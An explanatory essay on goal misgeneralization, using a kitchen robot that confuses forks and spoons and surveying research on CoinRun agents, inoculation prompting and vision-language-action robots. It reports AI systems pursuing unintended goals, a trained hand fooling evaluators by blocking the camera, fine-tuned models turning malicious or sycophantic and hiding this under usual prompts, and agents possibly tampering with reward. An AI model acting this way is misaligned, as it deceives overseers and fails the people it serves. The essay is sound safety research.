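As training continues, the robot learns to tell forks from spoons, and its category "cutlery" splits. The command can then apply only to forks, only to spoons, or still to both, depending mostly on the feedback the robot gets from then on.

Without further feedback, the command keeps covering both the fork and the spoon. Suppose the supervisor teaches it only at 2.5τ, the robot goes on learning about the four items from other experience, and the weights leading to the command stay fixed. The final response is then 1.15 to the fork and 0.81 to the spoon. The robot can now tell the two apart and will choose the fork if both are present, but it will still bring the spoon if there is no fork. If the command were taught for the first time at this stage, the response to the spoon would be only 0.37.

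More practice with the fork alone brings the response to the fork back down to 1 and lowers the response to the spoon only slightly, from 0.81 to 0.76. The command becomes attached to the fork alone only if she scores the two differently, for example by putting out a spoon without a fork and giving a score of 0 when the robot brings it.

She also has to do this at the right time. Before the split, "yes" to the fork and "no" to the spoon are almost contradictory, because the robot represents the two so similarly. If its representations stay fixed, the robot learns the correction nearly eight times more slowly at 2.5τ than at the end of training. But the correction would probably also change the representations. If the supervisor taught a separate name for each of the four items from the start, each item would have a second feature of its own. The singular value for fork against spoon would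 rise from 1 to √2, and the network would learn the distinction in 5.1τ instead of 6.9τ, so early corrections are still worth making.

The command can become attached to spoons if the feedback favors them. Suppose the supervisor is usually on the phone at dinner and accepts any piece of cutlery, and the spoons are closer to the robot than the forks. If the robot starts with a spoon and gets a score of 1, reinforcement learning makes it more likely to bring spoons, and over time it brings fewer and fewer forks. The supervisor can correct this by scoring spoons 0, provided the robot still occasionally brings a fork. If it brings a fork only once in a thousand attempts, it will fail about a thousand times on average before it has a success to learn from.

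Feedback cannot correct some mistakes. Scoring will not help a robot tell a fork from a spoon if its camera cannot show the tines. If the supervisor believes that the spoon is a fork, her feedback will teach the robot to make the same mistake.

### Goals stated in an old ontology

The split is a small case of a general problem. An agent's ontology is the set of categories it uses to describe the world, and its goal may refer to things in that ontology. If the agent adopts a better ontology, the goal may no longer have a clear meaning. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) calls this an ontological crisis. Its example is an agent that must maintain a certain temperature, which the agent understands as the movement of atoms. If the agent switches to quantum physics, its new description of the world may contain no atoms.

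De Blanc suggests translating the goal. Let U_old be a utility function, which gives a number to each state of the old ontology according to how desirable it is. A map φ takes each state of the new ontology to the old state that corresponds to it, and the translated goal is

U_new(x) = U_old(φ(x))

The difficulty is finding φ. In de Blanc's example, an agent believes it is in a corridor with four positions and wants to stand at the right end. Then it discovers that there are five. De Blanc's program looks for maps in both directions between the two models that let each predict the other's movements and observations as accurately as possible. In the best of ten runs, the map matched the ends of the long corridor to the ends of the short one, and matched the middle position to each of the short corridor's two inner positions with about equal probability. The agent's new goal is therefore to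 stand at the right end of the longer corridor, as most people would expect.

The same method would preserve the kitchen robot's mistake. The robot's old ontology has only "cutlery", with a utility of 1. Both the fork and the spoon correspond to cutlery, so U_new gives each of them 1. This translates the robot's old goal faithfully, but the supervisor never wanted cutlery in general, and a translation cannot recover a distinction that the old goal did not make.

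De Blanc admits that his method is ad hoc, covers only a limited class of models and would take too much computation for large ones. He also considers defining the goal only in terms of what the agent perceives, such as a reward signal, because a change of ontology would not affect such a goal. He rejects this because designers care about the world, and an agent that optimizes only the signal might tamper with it.

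In an essay on the web forum LessWrong, Kaj Sotala starts with how people handle such changes. When aircraft appeared, people had to decide whether owning land meant owning the air above it. Sotala thinks they decided by looking at their other values. A high-flying plane does a landowner no harm, and flying would be very difficult if pilots needed every owner's permission. Similarly, a physicist who learns that location is not a fundamental concept does not conclude that it is safe to step out of a sixth-floor window. Sotala suggests that an AI could revise an affected concept in whichever way brings the most reward, with reward still defined by the old model of the world.

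The robot's old reward is the same for forks and spoons, so this rule alone cannot choose between them either. The landowners had other values to help them decide. If the robot also knew that its supervisor wanted to eat salad, it could work out that she needed the fork. Commenters on Sotala's essay objected that everything now depends on getting the original reward right while the agent's model of the world is still poor. Sotala agreed that this is a key problem. Another commenter suggested that how people give the order matters, because saying "stay within the marked area over there" while pointing depends less on a theory of space than defining the box would.

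Stuart Armstrong, in *Beyond the human training distribution*, discusses changes that leave the supervisor unsure as well. He imagines an AI trained to run a company for the benefit of its shareholders. It makes partly sentient teddy bears from cloned human brain tissue and gives the prototypes to the shareholders. The government bans the product and the company closes, but the shareholders keep their rare and useful companions, as the AI had planned. The AI's goal is now ambiguous, because a high share price and a benefit to the shareholders no longer go together. People's moral categories don't clearly apply either, since few people have considered whether such a bear is more like a pet or a person.

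Armstrong answers that an advanced AI must learn to extend human values to new cases as people do, a skill he has also called concept extrapolation. He concedes that people's answers may depend on how they heard about the case and which analogy came to mind first. This is a serious problem for anyone hoping for a single correct extension, but he claims only that people's extensions are rarely disastrous. One commenter objected that an AI could know what people would judge to be evil and do it anyway. This objection seems right to me as far as it goes, because learning to extend a value is different from acting on it.

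### Whether early learning lasts

In the linear model, an early command keeps its broad meaning because nothing corrects it. Early training could also make later correction harder. Researchers first found signs of this in image networks. In 2019, Achille, Rovere and Soatto reported that networks trained too long on blurred pictures at the start never fully recovered once the pictures became sharp. They called this early stage a critical period, after the phase in which animals need normal vision to develop properly. Starting with upside-down pictures had no lasting effect, so the damage depended on the detail missing from the early pictures.

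In 2022, Nikishin and colleagues described a "primacy bias" in reinforcement learning, a tendency to rely too much on early experience. They reduced it by periodically resetting part of the network and retraining it on stored experience. The kitchen robot could in principle relearn a bad command this way, but only if its stored deliveries included some that distinguish forks from spoons.

Harwani and Zheng (2026), in *Sequential Pretraining Favors Large Models*, tested how the effect depends on size. They trained small and large image networks on pictures with random labels, then mostly on correctly labeled ones. The small networks ended up making more errors than networks of the same size that had started with correct labels, but this difference almost disappeared in the large networks. The small networks had enough capacity for the task, but they reused more of the units they had used to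 learn the random labels.

Harwani and Zheng also trained language models with 100 million to 1 billion parameters. Models that spent the first half of training on code, mathematics, German or Finnish ended up worse at predicting English than models trained on English throughout. This is weaker evidence about the effect of order, because the second group also saw far more English, although Harwani and Zheng say each half was long enough for learning to level off. Mixing some of the later English into the early training reduced the gap. A supervisor could similarly include, from the start, a few cases that separate forks from spoons.

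Early experience can also leave traces that ordinary tests miss. *Lost but not erased* (2026) trained speech models on one language and then switched them completely to another. The models kept internal traces of the first language even when they had no measurable skill in it, and these traces could help with later learning. A robot that has stopped bringing spoons may likewise retain some of the old connection, though the study did not test commands.

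The evidence from language models is mixed. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) cites several recent studies in which behavior learned early was hard to change with later training. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters and added stories about AI systems to the pretraining data, the general text a language model first learns from. They then asked the models to choose between a safe and a harmful action in thousands of written scenarios. After identical further training, and with a prompt asking for helpful and harmless answers, models that had seen extra stories about well-behaved AI chose the harmful action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for models that had not.

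The content of pretraining clearly mattered there, but its timing mattered much less. After further training, models chose harmful actions 13.2% of the time when the stories had appeared throughout pretraining, and 15.2% of the time when about a tenth as many stories had appeared only in the last 1%. Models given extra stories about badly behaved AI ended up choosing harmful actions less often than ordinary models did. Tice and colleagues trained each model only once, so small differences may be due to chance.

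Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) did not find a single best time to introduce safety material either. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, they began adding it at 0%, 20% or 60% of the way through a smaller model's training. Starting at 20% or 60% often made the model safer in ordinary use, but starting at 0% made it separate safe and harmful text more cleanly in its internal representations. An earlier start also meant more safety material in total, so the study cannot fully isolate the effect of timing.

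None of these experiments taught a network a command while it had only a coarse category and then tracked the command as that category split. Testing the kitchen story would require such an experiment, which would take little compute on a small network. Tice and colleagues remark that researchers have hardly studied how goals form in language models, so there is even less evidence for large systems.

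### Starting from a pretrained model

A language model normally learns to separate "fork" from "spoon" during pretraining, before anyone trains it to follow instructions. In the linear model, this is like teaching the command at 7τ instead of 2.5τ. The language model already has the category it needs, so the coarse stage is a poor explanation when a modern chatbot misunderstands a common word. That explanation applies better to robots that learn from scratch, and to distinctions that pretraining hardly covered, such as a family's own name for its good forks.

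Training by reward may depend especially heavily on the categories a model already has. *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) measured how far language models departed, after further training, from an approximation that keeps the original model's internal features fixed. Four models trained by reward departed by 0.04 to 0.13, while two trained on example answers departed by 12.7 and 17.9. The models also differed in their training data, so the training method may not explain the whole gap.

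In a smaller experiment, Nguyen and colleagues first trained a network on handwritten digits, with some digits much more common than others, and then rewarded it for correct answers. The more uneven the mix of digits in the first stage, the longer the network took to learn the rare ones. Concentrating on the rare digits eventually made it forget the common ones. A supervisor who relies on rewards to teach an unusual distinction may therefore need to train for longer, and should keep checking that the network still handles ordinary cases.

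Pretraining on text does not solve the problem of grounding for a robot, and models can have trouble with categories even within text. *LECAT* (2026) studied how two families of language models, Pythia and OLMo 3, learn about categories from their pretraining data, and found that they still had difficulty using a category flexibly in different contexts.

A pretrained model also has many more categories that a command could become attached to. It may have "what people use to eat salad" as well as "fork", and if the supervisor's examples fit both, having finer categories does not by itself remove the confound. Pretraining makes "fork" a likely choice because she used that word, but if she rewards deliveries without naming the object, the model has much less evidence about which category she means.

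## Why a mismatch stays hidden until conditions change

Suppose the supervisor trains the kitchen robot at 1,000 tables and always puts the fork to the left of the plate and the spoon to the right, as most people do. The fork's position is then a confound, so she can't tell from what the robot brings whether it learned "bring the object with tines" or "bring the object on the left". The two rules pick different objects only when someone swaps the fork and spoon.

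| Tables | Success with "tined object" | Success with "left object" |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 in training, fork always on the left | 100% | 100% |
| In use, 20% reversed | 100% | 80% |
| 1,000 in training, 10 reversed | 100% | 99% |

Testing the robot at another 1,000 tables would not reveal the mistake, because she sets these with the fork on the left too. If the robot's failure rate were 0.3% or more, the chance of 1,000 successes in a row would be under 5%, but this calculation assumes that the test tables are a fair sample of those the robot will meet in use. Researchers call a change between the situations in training and those in use a distribution shift. After such a shift, errors can appear quickly. If 20% of tables are reversed, a robot that follows the "left" rule has only an 11% chance of completing its first ten deliveries without an error.

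Ten reversed tables in training might not have been enough to prevent this. A neural network is trained to reduce its average error, and the "left" rule already removes nearly all of it, whereas a learner that discards any rule after one failure would have dropped "left" at the first reversed table. The ten failures still push the network toward using the tines, but whether it learns to do so depends on its inductive bias and the length of training, and a supervisor who is happy with 99% may stop training early.

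### Forks the network has not seen

Some shifts are much larger than others. In *Broadening the training set for alignment*, a LessWrong post, Herd illustrates this with a network that learns to recognize forks. He pictures the training data as an island. Familiar forks seen from a few held-out camera angles are still on land, a new fork of similar design is near the shore, and a two-tined wooden fork seen from below through a transparent table is far out to sea.

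Herd also distinguishes gaps inside the training range from gaps outside it. If the training forks have three or five tines, a fork with four is in a "lake", with training examples on both sides of it. If they have three to five tines, a fork with two or six is in a "bay", because its number of tines is outside the training range even though its material, shape and lighting are familiar. He expects that a network that has learned well will handle lake cases. In bay cases, people may be unsure whether the object is a fork, so the supervisor has to decide what she wants before she can add the right examples. He gives no accuracy figures for any of these tests.

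In these terms, the reversed table is in a bay, since everything about it is familiar except the side the fork is on. A person would hardly notice that change but would immediately notice a wooden fork, which would cause this robot no trouble as long as it lay on the left. The supervisor's sense of what is unusual is therefore a poor guide to where the robot will fail.

### Skill without the intended goal

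Langosco, Koch and colleagues reported the best-known experiments of this kind in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021). They trained agents on CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and avoids enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin was worth 10 points and was the only source of points. During training, it was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agents generally ran past it to the end of the level, still avoiding the obstacles competently.

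This is goal misgeneralization, in which a learner competently pursues an unintended goal that led to the same behavior as the intended one during training. The agent kept its skill and the points were correct throughout, so neither a lack of skill nor a faulty reward explains the failure. Nobody gave this agent a verbal instruction, but its situation matches the robot's, with "reach the coin" and "go right" in place of the two rules about the fork.

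Even after the shift, an agent's score can hide the error by looking like partial success, because an agent heading right often runs into the coin by accident. In a later study, *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained in the standard way got the coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The paper suggests that the trained agent may have scored higher simply because it was better at avoiding monsters and lava. In one level, it kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in plain view behind it.

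When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, agents went for it far more reliably in the test. Placing it at random in more levels helped further.

The original agent's behavior fit both "go right" and "go to the wall", so Langosco and colleagues made the wall passable to test which it had learned. The agent reached the wall 114 times and went through it every time, which supports "go right". But the agent's second network, the critic, which estimated how many points to expect, had learned a different substitute for the coin. Its estimates were highest just before the wall, and whether a coin was visible made no clear difference to them.

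An imperfect confound can also hide a mismatch. In another game, agents earned points for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. Chests outnumbered keys two to one in training, so collecting every key was a good strategy. When keys outnumbered chests, the agents still went out of their way to collect them all before opening the last chest.

There is also no simple rule for which feature a learner will follow. Langosco and colleagues rewarded an agent for reaching a yellow line in a maze, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem, which matched in color, 89% of the time. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to reach colored shapes in mazes and found instead that the agents' choices between unfamiliar objects depended more on shape than on color. Each agent's choices were also consistent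 enough that a single score per object predicted which of two objects the agent would choose more often in about 90% of held-out pairs.

Brown and Young retrained most of these agents on a second goal, and the agents kept favoring features of the first, which adds to the evidence that early learning can last. When the two goals shared a feature, such as being red, the agents also gave less weight to the second goal's new feature than they would have without the overlap. Similarly, if the robot learned to fetch red forks and then red spoons, the color might keep it from learning much about the spoon's shape.

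### Following the wrong leader

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes a mismatch that nobody had designed. An agent in a simulated landscape had to visit colored spheres in an order it did not know. In training it often had a partner that visited them in the correct order, and it learned to follow that partner. When the researchers substituted a partner that used a wrong order, the agent kept following and did far worse than if it had moved at random. Its inputs included its recent rewards, so it had the information it needed to notice the mistake.

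Their second case needed no reinforcement learning. They gave Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter language model, a prompt with ten worked arithmetic examples, each with two unknowns. In these examples, the computer asked for both values and then gave the answer. The model handled one or three unknowns correctly, but when asked to evaluate 6 + 2, it replied, "What's 6?" The prompt included an instruction to give the answer once all the values were known, but every example also fitted "ask at least one question first", and the model followed that pattern instead of the instruction.

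Sometimes conditions change only because a system runs for longer. Shah and colleagues trained agents to collect apples and avoid monsters, with shields available for protection. In runs of 25 steps, monsters were almost always present and shields were nearly always worth having. In runs of 200 steps, the agents often destroyed all the monsters, then kept collecting shields when they could have collected apples. Agents trained on runs of 100 steps had experienced a world without monsters and did not make this mistake.

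*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) formalizes the general result that training in an environment that is ambiguous between goals may produce an agent that pursues the wrong one. The argument shows only that this is possible. Shah and colleagues point out that they built many of their examples to fail, so the examples cannot show how common such failures are.

### Fine-tuning with more than one lesson

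The same ambiguity arises in fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing language model on a smaller set of examples. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on answers to school mathematics problems, all written in Spanish and in capital letters. The examples were consistent with using Spanish, using capitals, using both, or using either one only for mathematics. The model learned the broadest of these patterns and used both Spanish and capitals for unrelated questions too.

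Tan and colleagues changed what a model learned without changing any of the answers it was trained on. They added "You always speak in Spanish" to each training example and removed it after training. The resulting model answered new questions in English, though often still in capitals. When they added an instruction about capitals instead, the model answered in Spanish with almost no capitals. Tan and colleagues think the instruction makes the trait it names less surprising to the model, so training changes the model's general behavior less. The model must already connect the instruction with the trait. "You are Bob" worked on a smaller model only after they had taught that model that Bob speaks Spanish.

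Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) tested something closer to the fork on the left in a separate paper with the same main title, *Inoculation Prompting*. They fine-tuned a model to predict restaurant review ratings, choosing the training reviews so that those mentioning ambiance always had one of the two highest ratings and the rest never did. They then tested the model on reviews with the opposite pattern. It did much better if the training prompts had told it to rate reviews mentioning ambiance more highly, and the best wording recovered most of the accuracy lost to the confound. Naming the wrong feature, such as food or shoe size, worked much less well, so the method relies on the supervisor knowing, at least roughly, what the confound is.

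The effect of an instruction given during training can depend on its exact wording. In one experiment, Wichers and colleagues trained a small model on mathematics problems in which the user always proposed a correct solution and the model praised the user before working through the problem. The model learned to agree with users even when they were wrong. Telling it during training to "behave as if" the user's solution was correct reduced this tendency considerably, but changing "behave" to "respond" removed much of the benefit.

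An unwanted lesson that seems to be gone may only be hidden. Models fine-tuned to write insecure code sometimes start giving malicious answers on unrelated subjects, and Tan and colleagues largely prevented this by adding the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" during training. They also found that other instructions could bring the behavior back. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) examined such models more closely and found misaligned answers under several prompts, including benign ones. A developer who tested only with the usual prompt would have concluded that the problem was gone.

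In all of these experiments, the researchers planted the confound themselves. Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Chunky Post-Training*, looked for confounds that developers had left in by accident. They built one tool to search for odd behavior and another to trace it to the training data, and applied them to models including Claude 4.5, GPT-5.1, Grok 4.1 and Gemini 3. Some models rejected true facts when the question came in a particular format. Murray and colleagues attribute such failures to how developers assemble training data from many separate sets, each with accidental links between format and content. All of these models have since had successors, but developers still combine data sets.

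Even a developer who expects side effects may not guess which ones. In *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026) trained three models on one of 24 traits at a time and measured how the other traits changed. Training for cooperation made all three models more willing to comply with harmful requests. Predictions by Claude Opus 5.5, a much more capable model, had a correlation of only about 0.35 with the actual changes. Results from the same fine-tuning on the other models were better predictors, with a correlation of 0.71. The researchers ran each combination only once, so some of the unpredictability may be noise, but for now an experiment on another model seems a better guide than any theory of what a model will learn from the data.

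### The fork and the verdict on the fork

The labeler can introduce a confound, just as position on the table can, because each label records what she thought she saw. Eliezer Yudkowsky describes this problem in *Look where I'm pointing, not at my finger*, an essay on the website Arbital. One person puts objects in front of an AI's camera, and a second presses a button whenever she sees a strawberry on a pedestal. The AI is supposed to learn "strawberry", but the button presses fit "things that make her think of a strawberry" and "whatever gets the button pressed" equally well. A realistic plastic strawberry would fit both of these alternatives, and a small robot that ran over and pressed the button would fit the second.

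The kitchen supervisor's mistakes make the unwanted categories fit her labels better than the intended one. Suppose she labels 1,000 objects and, in poor light, mistakes five spoons for forks. The category "is a fork" matches 995 of her labels, while "looks like a fork to her" matches all 1,000. In Yudkowsky's example, a supervisor slips on a banana peel and accidentally labels a scarf as a strawberry. A theory about what moves the labeling button can explain that label, but nothing about strawberries can.

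More examples helped with the tables because a reversed table is evidence against "left", but they do not help here. No label she gives can be evidence against "looks like a fork to her". If she is right, both categories fit the label, and if she is wrong, only the unwanted one does. An experiment by the AI has the same flaw. If it shows her a plastic strawberry to find out which category she meant, she presses the button because it looks like a strawberry to her.

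Yudkowsky's conclusion assumes that the learner understands people well enough to model the supervisor and that it prefers whatever predicts her labels best. A learner biased toward simple categories could treat five odd labels as noise, since a model of her eyesight is much more complicated than a model of forks. He accepts that machine learning may be able to solve the problem, but he worries that a system may learn "strawberry" while it is weak and find the better-fitting category once it understands people, after testing has ended.

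A system can fool its supervisor without understanding anything about people, though. *Learning from human preferences* (OpenAI, 2017) describes agents trained on people's choices of the better clip in pairs of short videos. One agent, which was supposed to grasp an object with a simulated robot hand, learned to place the hand between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to be grasping it. People preferred those clips, and reinforcement learning made the movement more common. OpenAI fixed this by adding thick white lines to the scene so that the evaluators could judge depth. Without a change like this, showing evaluators more clips from the same angle would have further reinforced the trick.

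*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025), which identifies the object as a ball, proposes interpreting the feedback according to what the evaluator believed had happened. Holding the ball is worth r₁ to her, and having the hand in front of the ball is worth r₂. She approves of the misleading clip because she believes the hand is holding the ball, so her approval is evidence about r₁, but ordinary training treats it as evidence about r₂. Correcting this requires knowing what she believed, and r₂ still remains unknown until she watches a clip in which she can tell that the hand is only in front. Lang and Forré prove that the ambiguity disappears if her beliefs about the clips vary enough to cover all possible combinations of features. Their paper is theoretical, and they admit that nobody can specify a real person's beliefs exactly.

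The problem also occurs in AI systems that answer questions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing people that the answers were correct, but did not make the answers correct more often.

### What varied training data can fix

Varied training data often work well against confounds in the scene itself. Shah and colleagues repeated the CoinRun experiment and found that placing the coin at random within the last fifth of each level was enough for the agent to find it anywhere. But the amount of variety needed differs from task to task. Langosco and colleagues used a maze where the goal was a piece of cheese in the top right corner, and gradually enlarged the area in which the cheese could appear. The agent kept relying on the corner until that area was quite large.

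Variety is cheap for any feature the supervisor thinks of. Suppose she lists k irrelevant features, each of which picks out either the fork or the spoon, such as being on the left, being nearer the robot or lying on a napkin. If she tosses a coin for each feature at each of n tables, the expected number that still pick out the fork every time is

k / 2ⁿ

With 1,000 features and 20 tables, that is about 0.001. A network may need many more tables than this to stop using a convenient rule, but the number needed grows slowly with the number of features.

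The real difficulty is the features missing from the list. The supervisor may shuffle the cutlery for weeks while the ceiling lamp, the camera height and the set of forks stay the same. Shah and colleagues collect some confounds of this kind from medical imaging. One system for classifying skin lesions was more likely to call a lesion malignant if there was a ruler in the photograph. Another, for detecting pneumonia in chest X-rays, was more likely to report it in images from hospitals whose patients were sicker. More images from the same clinics and hospitals would have preserved both confounds.

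Collecting example tables from many households partly helps, because other people vary things that the supervisor would never have listed. But it cannot help with a feature that is the same everywhere at the time. Shah and colleagues imagine an assistant that learns before the COVID-19 pandemic to arrange a woman's meetings with friends, which she always holds in restaurants. "Book a restaurant" and "arrange what she prefers" lead to the same action in every example. When the pandemic begins, she wants video calls, but the assistant keeps booking restaurants. Its developers could have collected examples from thousands of other people before the pandemic and found almost none in which the two instructions led to different actions.

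## Errors in robots and vehicles

Many robots that follow written instructions run on a vision-language-action model, a neural network that turns camera images and an instruction into movements. Such a model can score above 90% on a standard test even though its movements hardly depend on the instruction.

### From picture and words to movement

Suppose the kitchen robot runs on such a model and its supervisor types "pick up the fork". *Clutter-Robust Vision-Language-Action Models through Object-Centric and Geometry Grounding* (Vo, Hanyu and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical setup. One camera looks over the robot's shoulder and another sits on its wrist. A program shrinks each picture to 224 by 224 pixels, and a network pretrained on pictures and text from the web combines the pictures with the instruction. The last part of the model produces a series of movements, each specifying the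 joint angles and whether the gripper opens or closes. The robot carries out ten of them in about a second, takes new pictures and starts again.

None of these steps has the specific job of finding the fork. Developers train the model on human demonstrations, by maximizing the average of

log π(τ | o, q, l)

where π is the probability that the model gives to the demonstrated movement τ, o stands for the pictures, q for the position of the robot's joints and l for the instruction. If each scene in training comes with only one instruction, the pictures alone determine l. A model that ignores the words and computes π(τ | o, q) can then reach the same maximum, so training gives it no reason to use them. The scene has become a confound for the instruction.

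The robot can go wrong at three points. Its category may be too broad, perhaps because it cannot see the difference. If a picture 224 pixels wide covers a metre of table, each pixel covers about 4.5 millimetres, which is wider than a tine. The link from word to object may fail, so that the model can distinguish forks from spoons but the word "fork" does not direct the arm to the fork. Or the fault may be in control, and the gripper reaches for the fork but misses. Changing the table or the instruction helps to tell these faults apart:

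| Fault | Fork and spoon on the table | Only a spoon on the table | Nonsense instead of an instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Category: "fork" includes spoons | Brings either one | Brings the spoon | Does nothing |
| Link: the word has no effect | Makes its usual movement | Makes its usual movement | Makes its usual movement |
| Control: the gripper misses | Reaches for the fork and misses | Does nothing | Does nothing |

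### Grasping at nothing

Developers most often compare these models on LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks. Its test tasks differ from the training tasks only in the objects' starting positions, and only very slightly. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) made larger changes in *LIBERO-PRO*. In one task, the robot was told to pick up the salad dressing and put it in a basket. When they replaced the dressing with alphabet soup, the robot picked up the soup.

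When they removed the dressing and left its place empty, the arm still reached for the usual spot and grasped at the air. It also made nearly the same movement when the instruction was "xxx". Neither the word nor the object it named had much influence on the movement. These results suggest that the error came from the link, rather than from a category mismatch in which the model's category for "salad dressing" included soup.

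Zhou and colleagues present these cases as examples and do not count how often they occurred. Their main benchmark, with 50 runs per task, gives firmer evidence. Three models that had passed more than 90% of the standard tasks failed almost completely when the objects changed places or the task changed slightly. On one group of tasks with moved objects, the best model, π0.5 from Physical Intelligence, succeeded in 38% of runs, while the other two scored zero.

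### One table, several instructions

In *LangGap*, Hou and Zhao (2026) kept the tabletop setup the same and changed only the instruction. They tested π0.5 on 40 official LIBERO tasks and 59 new ones, running each task 20 times. The model succeeded in 93.8% of runs on the official tasks but only 21.4% on the new ones.

| What the new instruction changed | Example | Success |
|---|---|---|
| The object | Pick up the ramekin, not the bowl | 29.3% |
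| The destination | Put it on the stove, not on the plate | 0% |
| The description of the object | The bowl next to the plate, not the one next to the ramekin | 11.0% |
| The action | Open the drawer instead of moving the bowl | 31.7% |

The robot never went to a new destination in 260 runs. Lack of skill probably doesn't explain this, since Zhou and colleagues had seen a model put a bowl on the stove when that task was familiar. The 29.3% success rate for new objects is an average across tasks that ranged from 0% to 80%. When the instruction named a ramekin or cookies instead of the bowl, the robot succeeded in 3 of 160 runs. Hou and Zhao think the robot succeeded when a new instruction happened to resemble something in its training.

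They trace the problem to LIBERO's layouts, most of which have only one task. If a scene has k different tasks, a model that ignores the instruction can succeed in at most 1/k of them, so putting several tasks in the same scene makes the instruction necessary. The wording in training data often lacks variety as well. Hou and Zhao cite an audit of robot training sets in which fewer than 2% of the instructions were linguistically unique.

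Training on such scenes helped mainly when the training set was small. With five new tasks and one official task in the training data, success on the new tasks rose from 0% to 28% (14 of 50 runs). When Hou and Zhao trained on the same five tasks and all 40 official ones, success on the new tasks was only 4%. The new tasks then supplied roughly one in eight training examples, and in most of the others the model could still predict the movement from the picture alone. A much smaller share of varied examples had helped the CoinRun agents, so the share alone does not predict whether a model will learn the intended rule.

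Training on one new task alone raised its success rate from 3.75% to 90%, but Hou and Zhao attribute this to memorization.

### Grasping and choosing

A single success rate combines two abilities, choosing the right object and picking it up. Emukpere, Deffayet and Renders (2026) measured them separately in *Robust Skills, Brittle Grounding*, using a simulation with an apple, an orange, a mug, a marker and a Rubik's cube. They trained a small model called SmolVLA under several conditions and counted how often it ended up holding the named object, how often it picked up any object, and how often the gripper finished within five centimetres of the named object. Each row of the table reports 100 runs.

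| Where the objects could be | Held the named object | Picked up any object | Finished near the named object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each in its own region, 4 × 6 cm | 90% | 98% | 100% |
| Each in its own region, 8 × 12 cm | 37% | 48% | 93% |
| Each in its own region, 12 × 16 cm | 41% | 50% | 100% |
| Anywhere on the table | 2% | 12% | 4% |
| In small regions, familiar pairings of object and region | 44% | 57% | 100% |
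| In small regions, new pairings | 0% | 31% | 2% |

With the two larger region sizes, the gripper nearly always reached the named object but often failed to pick it up, so most of those failures came from controlling the gripper. A region also gave the model a clue to where each object would be, so these results do not show whether it could have found the orange without that clue.

The last two rows test this. During training, each object appeared in three of the five regions, and in the final test it appeared in one of the other two. The model had seen every object and every region before, but it almost never reached the named object. It picked up something in 31 runs but never ended up holding the named object, whereas choosing at random would have been right about six times. The word probably still affected the movement, but by sending the arm to places where that object had been during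 training. This is a fault in the link, like the example of the fork that was always on the left.

When objects could be anywhere on the table, SmolVLA picked one up in only 12% of runs, and those it picked up were correct about as often as random choice would predict. With a single object on the table, where it had no choice to make, it still succeeded in only 15% of runs. The phrase "robust skills" therefore overstates SmolVLA's performance outside the smallest regions. Increasing the training data from 10,000 to 100,000 demonstrations made no real difference to SmolVLA and raised the success rate of the larger π0.5 only from 4% to 6%.

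### Asking for mustard when there is only ketchup

Vo and colleagues ran a simpler test on a real robot. They put one grocery item on the table, asked for either that item or a different one, and ran every combination of four items 20 times. If asked for mustard when there is only ketchup, the robot should leave the ketchup alone. Three models (π0, π0-FAST and π0.5) picked up the wrong item in most combinations, often in more than 75% of runs.

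Before this test, Vo and colleagues had fine-tuned the models on 2,000 demonstrations, 250 for each of eight groceries. Each demonstration showed a single item beside a bin, and the instruction named that item. A model could therefore fit every example by picking up whatever was there. The models succeeded at least 80% of the time when the named item was alone on the table, but their success rate fell below 10% as Vo and colleagues added other items. With eight items on the table, a robot that grasped well but chose at random would succeed 12.5% of the time.

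Their solution uses another system to choose the objects. One program outlines everything in the picture and numbers each outline. Qwen3-VL, a general vision-language model, then identifies which objects the instruction mentions and outputs their numbers. Everything else in the picture is blacked out, and another program replaces the remaining colors with a map of distances. π0 then receives the picture and plans the movement. It no longer has to find the ketchup among seven other groceries, because only the ketchup and the bin remain in the picture.

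The new system correctly refused to pick up a wrong item about 95% of the time, compared with at most 40% for the unmodified models. With seven distracting items on the table, it succeeded about 80% of the time. In a separate comparison in clutter, hiding the irrelevant objects alone raised π0's success rate from 5% to 71%, and the full system reached 85%. The arm could evidently pick up these items once something else had chosen them, so the original failure was mainly in matching the instruction to the right item.

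This design can still confuse categories. If Qwen3-VL counted spoons as forks, π0 would receive a picture of a spoon and pick it up. The outlining program can also merge two neighbouring objects in a crowded scene. With π0, the extra steps increase the time per task from about 26 seconds to 30.

### Robots that followed the instruction

Other tests had better results. In *Bridging Embodiment Gaps*, Su, Meo and colleagues (2025) trained models to control a soft, flexible robot arm. In one task, the instruction was to put either the orange or the milk on a plate, and the table also held a yogurt and a baguette. The model OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in seven of ten trials. It was trained on 50 demonstrations of each instruction in similar scenes, so it needed the words to predict the movement. It also had an added component that uses the instruction to adjust how the model processes the picture.

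Ten trials is a small sample. A robot that always grasped successfully but chose at random between the orange and the milk would get at least seven right about 17% of the time. The result is stronger evidence against a robot that chooses at random among all four foods.

Su and colleagues also trained models to feed marshmallows to a person, then replaced the marshmallows with an orange. Both models they tested stopped partway instead of offering the orange. They conclude that the instruction guided the movement, but all 20 demonstrations of this task used the same instruction, so a model that ignored the words and had learned only what marshmallows look like might have stopped too. The result shows that these models did not grasp just anything, which is more than Vo and colleagues found, but it provides little evidence that the models linked the word to the object.

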